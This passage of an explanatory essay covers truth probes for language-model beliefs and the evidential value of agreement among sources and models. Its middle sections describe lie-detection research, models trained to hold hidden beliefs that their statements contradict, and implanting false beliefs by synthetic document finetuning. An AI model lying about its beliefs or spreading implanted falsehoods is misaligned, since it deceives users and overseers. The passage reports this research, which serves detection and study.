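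CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% despite a low loss. In the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages should prevent this in a probe that computes a single weighted sum, but these probes had an extra layer, which could have detected differences that remained after the subtraction.

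Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that such probes might detect close association instead of truth. Paris and France are closely associated even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France", so a probe for close association would work on affirmative statements and fail on negated ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations, although the two aligned in later layers. Fitting probes on statements together with their opposites improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

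Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Their approximation for the activations is

activation ≈ topic average + *τ***g** + *τp***h**,

where *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction **g** always points from false to true. The direction **h** does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones.

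If a probe picks up one unit each from **g** and **h**, it scores true affirmative statements 2 and false ones −2, but it scores every negated statement 0 because the two contributions cancel. If it picks up one unit from **g** and two from **h**, it gets the negated statements backwards. Researchers can isolate **g** by fitting on both affirmative and negated statements. With this method, Bürger and colleagues classified 94% of simple statements correctly and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

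Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the models rather than the probes. They fitted probes only on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes generalised on none of the subjects for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six for the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. But a control experiment makes it unlikely that the pattern came from the probes alone. When they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 on one subject, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

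The two explanations are compatible. A weaker model may contain a general truth direction alongside a stronger direction that depends on whether the statement contains "not", and a probe fitted only on affirmative statements will then mix the two.

### Changing the activations

A direction in a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones perfectly even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model used such a direction, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations and observed the output. They gave Llama 2 two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third, they added the probe's direction to its activations if the translation was false and subtracted it if the translation was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one,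 as measured by the probe.

They then compared the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE before and after the shift. Suppose this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.4. The shift has then covered 1.2 of the 1.6 gap, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

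| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average true and false activations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference between likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions in the first three rows come from probes fitted on statements about cities and their negations, so the effects carried over to a different subject. These three probes classified the translations about equally well, but their effects differed greatly in the smaller model, so a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the direction it found.

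The last row gives a reason to be cautious about the causal test. The direction in that row came from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes fitted on that text classified statements poorly overall, but the direction still changed the model's labels. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the translations.

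Labelling a sentence TRUE is also only a small part of what a belief should do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using that representation as a belief. Nobody has a comprehensive test of this kind, because researchers don't understand how models combine beliefs with everything else that shapes their output. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activations along one direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation, which complicates such tests.

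### Whose belief a probe finds

A base model can continue an essay by a climate scientist or by someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) discusses the "Persona Selection Model", a theory that models constantly infer which character suits the context because training rewarded them for writing as each text's author would. If so, a probe on a base model might find what the likely author believes. This differs from the reporter that imitates a human observer, because the author changes with the text.

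Developers train chat models to act as one particular assistant, so that assistant is a natural reference point for what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what this assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters who contradicted it.

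At first, most probes separated the two groups well. But a probe could do this by recognising the instruction to play a character, which preceded only the false answers. The researchers therefore placed both answers after that instruction. In another test, they asked for an answer in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets, to find out whether probes confused truth with obedience. These are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

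| What the researchers fitted the probe on | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

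The last probe, which is their own, had training data that included questions where obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, so obedience could not stand in for truth. Its high score shows that the assistant's answer could still be read from the model when the model was set up to play someone who denies it. This probe did worst on fictional characters, perhaps because a question such as whether British law permits only one party has a different right answer inside the novel.

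Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for known confusions but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the default belief in their data is always true. The experiment therefore can't show whether a probe would detect a false belief that the assistant really holds.

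### Beliefs that researchers put there

Testing that requires a model with a known false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to create such beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to the obviously wrong claim that gravity follows an inverse *cube* law.

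They compared three methods. One put a persuasive description of the claim in the prompt, and another edited the model's weights directly. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

The tests of whether a belief survived reframing used tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the belief through prompting or document training usually passed these tests, while directly edited models did poorly.

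In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Under these challenges, prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims. Asking another document-trained model to reason for longer also made little difference.

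Slocum and colleagues then fitted a truth probe on general knowledge. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. This is good evidence that truth probes can track what a model currently treats as true, even when that is false. But the probe classified prompted claims the same way, though the models readily abandoned them, so its output didn't measure how firmly a model held a claim.

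In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction that could expose implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They fitted each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false news from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false claims about earlier events.

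Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference instead.

Some implanted beliefs passed one test but failed another. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a person did this, we might say that they held the belief inconsistently, or that they had learned the rule only for one kind of exercise.

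Hidden beliefs are a harder test for probes, because the model's statements contradict them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) describes 13 models trained to hold such beliefs, which show up in their written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), partly because the experiment selected beliefs that were readable there.

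### How firmly a model holds a belief

Other researchers have measured stability without implanting anything. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues relabelled some statements that are neither true nor false and measured how far this moved a probe's boundary between true and not true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to prompted answers as well as probes, and links stability to how familiar the content is.

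*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief should remain probable given anything else the believer doesn't reject. If a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

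A probe sorts statements into believed, disbelieved and undecided. For each belief *P* and each other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve, applying the probe to the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" gives an estimate of the probability of *P* given *x*. The stability of *P* is the share of these statements for which the estimate is above a threshold. If it is above the threshold for 176 out of 200 statements, the stability of *P* is 0.88. The threshold is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs, which can be as low as one third because the probe has three categories. A statement can therefore count as a belief here even if its probability is below one half.

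Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more on average when the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. This held in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

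The measure thus predicts something about behaviour that probability alone does not. The same claims also tended to be unusually fragile across different models. This could reflect how the claims relate to others inside each model, but Dies and colleagues caution that it could also come from the wording of the statements or from the probe.

### One set of beliefs or many

These experiments bear on whether a model has one underlying set of beliefs or a different set in each context. Some of the results favour a single set. The assistant's answers can still be read from the model's internals when it plays a conspiracy theorist, and the model often abandons claims introduced by a prompt when they are challenged. Probes for general facts also largely kept working through the long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Playing a flat-earther may even require a single set of beliefs,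 since the model has to know which ordinary facts the character would deny.

The case for many sets rests on claims for which the probes and the model's answers change together. After the conversation about chakras, both the probe readings and Gemma's answers on that subject reversed, leaving no sign that the model still held its earlier view. The model with the false law of gravity likewise had no single answer across tasks.

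A model's answer can change without the model switching to a different character. People revise their beliefs when they learn something, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that models can update temporarily on information in a prompt. Such an update could explain why a persuasive description makes a probe classify a false claim as true. It explains the chakra conversation less well, because praise for chakras is hardly evidence about them, and a switch of character seems more likely there. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires any stability over time.

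The results best fit a model whose beliefs about general facts hold across most contexts but whose views on contested or unfamiliar subjects depend more on the conversation. A claim that a model believes something is therefore incomplete without the context, such as the default assistant at the start of a conversation.

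## How much agreement raises the probability of uncertain answers

A sincere belief can be false, so knowing what a model believes doesn't settle how likely it is to be right. When nobody can check an answer directly, often the only evidence for it is that it fits with other answers. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion*, thought this was good evidence, though never enough for certainty. He wrote that probable opinions that cohere "become more probable than any one of them would be individually". He gave the example that if our dreams fitted together from night to night as well as our days do, we would hardly know whether to believe our dreams or waking life.

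Taken literally, Russell's claim breaks a rule of probability, because the probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either one. Mayo-Wilson, in *Russell on Logicism and Coherence*, suggests that Russell meant a kind of evidential support, which he later called credibility. We can also read the claim as one about conditional probability. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.6, and the probability that both are true is 0.5. The pair is less probable than either claim, but if we learn that one is true, the probability of the other rises from 0.6 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

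The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how agreement could have this effect, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Witnesses who tell the truth would agree without luck, but false witnesses rarely would, because each could tell any of a huge number of stories. Lewis compared agreement among false witnesses to drawing the only white marble from a large collection several times in a row.

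### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then says that

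new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

For example, 60 of the 100 claims in the earlier list were true. The model labelled 45 of the 60 true claims and 5 of the 40 false claims "true". The likelihood ratio of that label is 0.75/0.125, or 6. The label therefore raises the odds that a claim is true from 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of 90%, as before.

Suppose several sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct. A "yes" from one source has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. These ratios multiply if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that one report doesn't change the probability of another once the truth is fixed. Starting from even odds, *n* agreeing reports give odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1. Five reports give odds of 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and ten give odds of 58 to 1, or 98%.

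The claim's starting probability also matters. If it were only 1%, the same ten reports would raise it to 37%.

If each source is right only 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand agreeing reports do not change the odds. If each is right 40% of the time, agreement is evidence against the claim. Each source therefore needs some credibility of its own, though a little is enough if there are many sources. If each is right 50.5% of the time, about 150 agreeing reports raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 95%. Van Cleve argues in *Can Beliefs Be Justified through Coherence Alone?* that beliefs need more than minimal initial credibility before coherence can justify them.

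Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and a witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that he did it rises from 1% to only 10%. The likelihood ratio is 11, so a second witness who also names Steve raises it to 55%, and a third to 93%. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, applies the same reasoning to two witnesses whose unusual story would clear a defendant. The story would sound invented if only one witness told it, but two witnesses who each made up a story independently would probably tell different ones.

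This calculation assumes that mistaken witnesses spread their guesses across many people. If Steve has a criminal record and half of mistaken witnesses name him when he is innocent, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.1/0.45, or 0.22. Each further witness who names him makes his guilt *less* likely. A popular misconception can have this effect on a language model's answers.

### When the reports may share a source

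Witnesses may also agree because they have talked to one another or read the same newspaper. Return to the yes-or-no question, and suppose there is a 20% chance that every report copies a single source, which is itself right 60% of the time. Otherwise the reports are independent. If all *n* reports say yes, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.4).

| Agreeing reports | Probability of "yes" if independent | Probability that the reports are copies | Probability of "yes" overall |
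|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 47% | 69% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 61% |

After the third report, further agreement makes the answer less probable because it is also evidence that the reports are copies of a single one. Ten independent sources of this quality would give the same answer only about 0.6% of the time, whereas ten copies always do. After ten matching reports, we should be almost sure that they are copies, which together provide only as much evidence as the original report.

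A single dissenting report would rule out copying. Nine reports of "yes" and one of "no" have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5⁸, or about 26, which gives a probability of 96%. In this example, a nine-to-one split is therefore much stronger evidence than unanimous agreement.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in a model of police identity parades. In the model, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in a badly run parade they pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of parades are badly run and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if one parade in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. In this model, the probability eventually falls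 towards 50% as more witnesses agree, because a badly run parade provides no information about guilt.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. The Talmud explains the rule differently, saying that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But the calculation shows why the rule may be less strange than it sounds.

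### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting agreement concerns majorities. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, review a family of results that began with a theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It has four conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of which is right.
- The group decides by majority vote.
- Every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
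- The votes are independent once we fix which answer is right.

Under these conditions, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five, and about 98% with 101.

These figures apply before anyone counts the votes. After the count, only the margin affects the probability, since each "no" cancels a "yes". If 101 such voters, each right 60% of the time, split 51 to 50, the winning answer has a 60% probability of being right, the same as if one person had voted.

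Independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Suppose 1,000 people read the same forecast and then vote on whether it will rain. Their votes aren't independent given only the actual weather, because a bad forecast misleads them all. Conditioning on the forecast as well restores independence, but then the voters are no longer likely to be right whenever the forecast is wrong. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this tension is fundamental. They attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises, but defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. Their earlier theorem (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) supports the weaker conclusion under conditions they consider defensible.

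### Whether coherence can create credibility

Philosophers have argued about agreement mainly because of a problem with justification. If every belief needs support from another belief, the chain of reasons seems either to go on forever or to circle back on itself. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that have some support of their own. Coherentists hold that a system of beliefs can be justified by how well its parts support one another.

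In 1985, Laurence BonJour used Lewis's witness example to defend coherentism. He argued that if the witnesses are independent and enough of their reports agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, and "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". Lewis had thought that each report needed some initial credibility.

Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof is short when stated in odds. If a report has no credibility of its own, hearing it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is also 1 and their agreement doesn't raise the probability of the claim.

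BonJour's view may seem plausible because a report can be useless by itself even when its likelihood ratio isn't 1. A witness who raises the probability of Steve's guilt from 1% to 10% could never convince a jury alone, but has still made his guilt ten times as probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that the claim have a probability of 0.5 after a single report. A report that raises an unlikely claim to 0.5 is strong evidence for it.

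Huemer later decided that his objection had assumed too much. In Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper, he replaces conditional independence with a weaker condition. Given that the first witness asserts the claim, the second must be more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. Two made-up examples show what this allows. In both, the claim starts at even odds:

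| Who asserts the claim | Example 1, if true | Example 1, if false | Example 2, if true | Example 2, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 40% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Only the first | 10% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the second | 10% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

In Example 1, each witness asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one report alone is no evidence for it. Yet if both witnesses assert the claim, the coherence of their reports raises its probability to 40/65, or 62%. Its probability also rises to 62% if neither witness asserts it. Huemer proves that this always happens under these assumptions, and he presumes that coherentists wouldn't want this result.

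His solution is to redefine what it means for a witness to have no credibility. Under his definition, the probability of the claim should stay the same if one witness asserts it and the other doesn't. Example 2 meets this condition, and there the probability rises to 67% if both witnesses assert the claim and falls to 33% if neither does.

However, the new definition still allows a single report to raise the probability of a claim, which is what Lewis asked for. Someone who has heard only the first witness doesn't yet know which row applies. The probability will rise if the second witness agrees and stay at 50% otherwise, so the first report must already have raised it. In Example 2, the first report raises the probability to 60%. Huemer's reply therefore shows that coherentism is compatible with probability theory, but only if "no credibility" can describe a report that would raise the probability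 of a claim by itself. He still finds coherentism implausible.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

Whether or not coherence needs credible sources, a more coherent set of claims may not be more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not "truth-conducive" in this sense, using a detective story that Olsson (2002) retells in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*. A detective has witnesses who saw Mr Dunnit commit a murder, and another who saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the set more coherent, since the twin explains the conflict, but less probable, because more claims have to be true at once.

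Olsson objects that this ignores the evidence for the extra belief. The encyclopedia uses a simpler case, in which one person reports that Tweety is a bird, another that Tweety can't fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals, made up of 49 flying birds, 49 flightless mammals, one ostrich and one penguin. Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2%, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 1%. Suppose also that each informant has an 80% chance of making their report if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. After the first two reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 8%. After the third, the probability that all three reports are true is 14%. The set of three is more probable after three reports than the set of two was after two, because the third report adds evidence.

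Any test of whether coherence is truth-conducive must therefore compare how probable sets of claims are given the reports. It must also hold other things equal, since a coherent story from liars may be less probable than a less coherent one from honest people. Two impossibility results show that even under these conditions, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable.

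Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved the first in 2003. They assumed that the witnesses are conditionally independent, that each has some credibility, and that the two sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true. They also assumed that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Here is an example of how their argument works, with two sets of three claims:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
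|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 70% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 31% | 27% |
| All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 77% | 79% |

Set 1 is more probable than Set 2 if the witnesses are weak, but less probable if they are strong. When the claims in Set 1 are not all true, they are usually all false, and three agreeing reports count heavily against that even if the witnesses are weak. Strong witnesses nearly rule out every case with two or three false claims, so the comparison then depends on the prior probability that exactly one claim is false, which is higher in Set 1. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of witness reliability.

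Olsson's 2005 theorem shows that more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true, even when just two witnesses make the same report. It compares cases in which the witnesses have the same initial probability of being reliable but the prior probability of the claim differs. Suppose that each witness either knows the truth or guesses at random. One pair names the same suspect out of 100, and another pair gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence, P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), gives the first pair a score of 100 and the second a score of 2. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the truth, the first pair is more likely to be right (99% against 90%). If that chance is only 1%, the first pair is less likely to be right (4% against 51%). The theorem applies to every measure that gives such agreement different scores under different prior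 probabilities.

Huemer rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on content. One witness who makes a claim twice produces the same content as two witnesses who make it once each, but only the second case should count as coherence. He also wants each individual claim to have the same prior probability in both sets. In the table above, the claims in Set 1 have an average prior of 30% and those in Set 2 an average of 47%, so Huemer would exclude the comparison. For sets of three claims, this extra condition stops the order from reversing as reliability changes. According to the encyclopedia, however, holding more and more things equal could eventually make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

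Agreement still has some value despite both theorems. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one under almost all the established measures of coherence. But converting a coherence score into a probability requires knowing how reliable the sources are and how plausible the claims were beforehand.

### One model asked many times

When a researcher rewords a question or samples another answer, the new answer comes from the same model, trained on the same text. Its agreement with the first answer is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source would be.

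In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of only about 1.2. This makes 40 or more matching samples weaker evidence than the answer of one independent witness who is right 60% of the time.

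The factor was about 1.9 for a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, when it wrote out its reasoning. Ding also ran a small test with Claude Opus 4.7, whose high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. A few of the benchmark's answers may be mistaken, which would make some agreement look less reliable than it was.

Different prompts often led to the same error. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, although usually only two or three asked each question. Changing the order of the options was more revealing, as GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same across three orders on just 35% of 48 questions. Some of the agreement among its answers had therefore come from an option's position rather than its content.

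### Different models with the same errors

Asking several models should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree slightly more often than the random baseline.

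Later studies also found that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

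Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Each reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine models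 were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Reading activations instead of answers doesn't remove the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models and measured how often two of them accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and these errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

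If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%. Truth probes lowered the average rate at which both accepted a false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' outputs (0.28 against 0.25).

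Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. For one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the rate rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models' outputs accepted were false.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some errors shared by two models without using labels. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they have both accepted the same false claim. But if both accept only the false statement, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the true one.

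Researchers don't need to assume independence if they measure how often agreement is right on questions with known answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were therefore about 10 to 1, whereas independent judges would have given odds of thousands to one. The measured figure includes the effect of shared errors, but only errors that can be detected with the answer key. On questions that people can't answer, the models may share other errors, and nobody can measure how often.

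## Whether agreement alone can make an answer certain

Some doubt seems to remain however many independent sources agree on an answer. Bertrand Russell thought that agreement alone could never remove all of it. At the end of chapter XIII of *The Problems of Philosophy*, he wrote that coherence "never gives absolute certainty, unless there is certainty already at some point" in the system.

### Three senses of "certain"

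Whether Russell was right depends partly on what "certain" means. People use the word in at least three senses:

- Probability 1: the answer has a credence of exactly 1. Someone with this credence should be willing to stake everything they own on the answer to win a penny.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the answer is probable enough to act on. The threshold might be 99% for a pub quiz and much higher for a nuclear plant.
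- Infallibility: the person who holds the answer could not be mistaken about it.

A claim with probability 1 can still be false. An overconfident person can give a credence of 1 to a false claim, and error can be possible even when a probability of 1 is correct. If a machine picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, with infinitely many decimal places, the probability that it won't pick exactly 0.5 is 1, because there are infinitely many equally likely alternatives, but it could still pick 0.5.

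Agreement can put an answer beyond reasonable doubt. Starting from even odds, 35 matching reports from independent sources that are each right 60% of the time leave less than one chance in a million that the answer is wrong. Russell accepted this, writing that doubtful hypotheses can become "pretty nearly certain" when they bring order to a mass of probable opinion. But his claim was about something stronger, "indubitable knowledge", which suggests infallibility. Probability 1 is easier to test for than infallibility.

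### Why some doubt remains

Russell doesn't spell out his argument in the chapter, but the odds version of Bayes' rule allows a reconstruction:

1. Before the reports agree, the claim is uncertain, so its odds are finite.
2. The reports could also agree if the claim were false, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is finite.
3. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, and the product of two finite numbers is finite.
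4. Finite odds correspond to a probability below 1.

This argument holds for any finite amount of evidence. A million matching reports from the sources above would give odds of 1.5 multiplied by itself a million times, which is enormous but still finite.

Someone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject step 1 or step 2. Rejecting step 1 means holding that the claim was certain before anyone agreed about it. Rejecting step 2 means being sure that the reports could not have agreed on a falsehood, for example because one witness never makes mistakes. That witness's report is then enough, and the others' agreement adds nothing. Either way, something was already certain, as Russell required.

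The probability of the claim can also approach 1 as a limit as the number of matching reports grows, though nobody will ever collect infinitely many. Even the limit is 1 only if we are certain that the sources are independent and reliable. A small chance that every report copies the same source keeps the limit below 1, as the earlier example of copied reports showed.

Doubt about reliability has a similar effect. Suppose the sources are independent, and there is a 90% chance that each is right 60% of the time, but a 10% chance that each is right only 40% of the time. If *n* sources all say yes, the likelihood ratio is

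(0.9 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.4ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.6ⁿ).

If the odds start even, ten matching reports give a probability of 89%. As *n* grows, the ratio approaches 9, so the probability can't rise above 90%, however many reports agree. Sources that are usually wrong would also agree on "yes" when the right answer is no, and more agreement can't rule this out. The answer therefore never becomes more probable than the assumption that the sources are better than chance. If nobody knows which end of a probe's scale means "true", each end is equally likely, and the limit is 50%.

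### When only one answer fits

Logic sometimes seems to produce certainty from consistency alone. Suppose we know only that exactly one of Anna and Ben came to a party, and that if Anna came, Ben did too. If Anna had come, both would have been there, which contradicts the first fact. So Ben came and Anna didn't. This is the only combination consistent with both facts, and we found it without separate evidence about either person.

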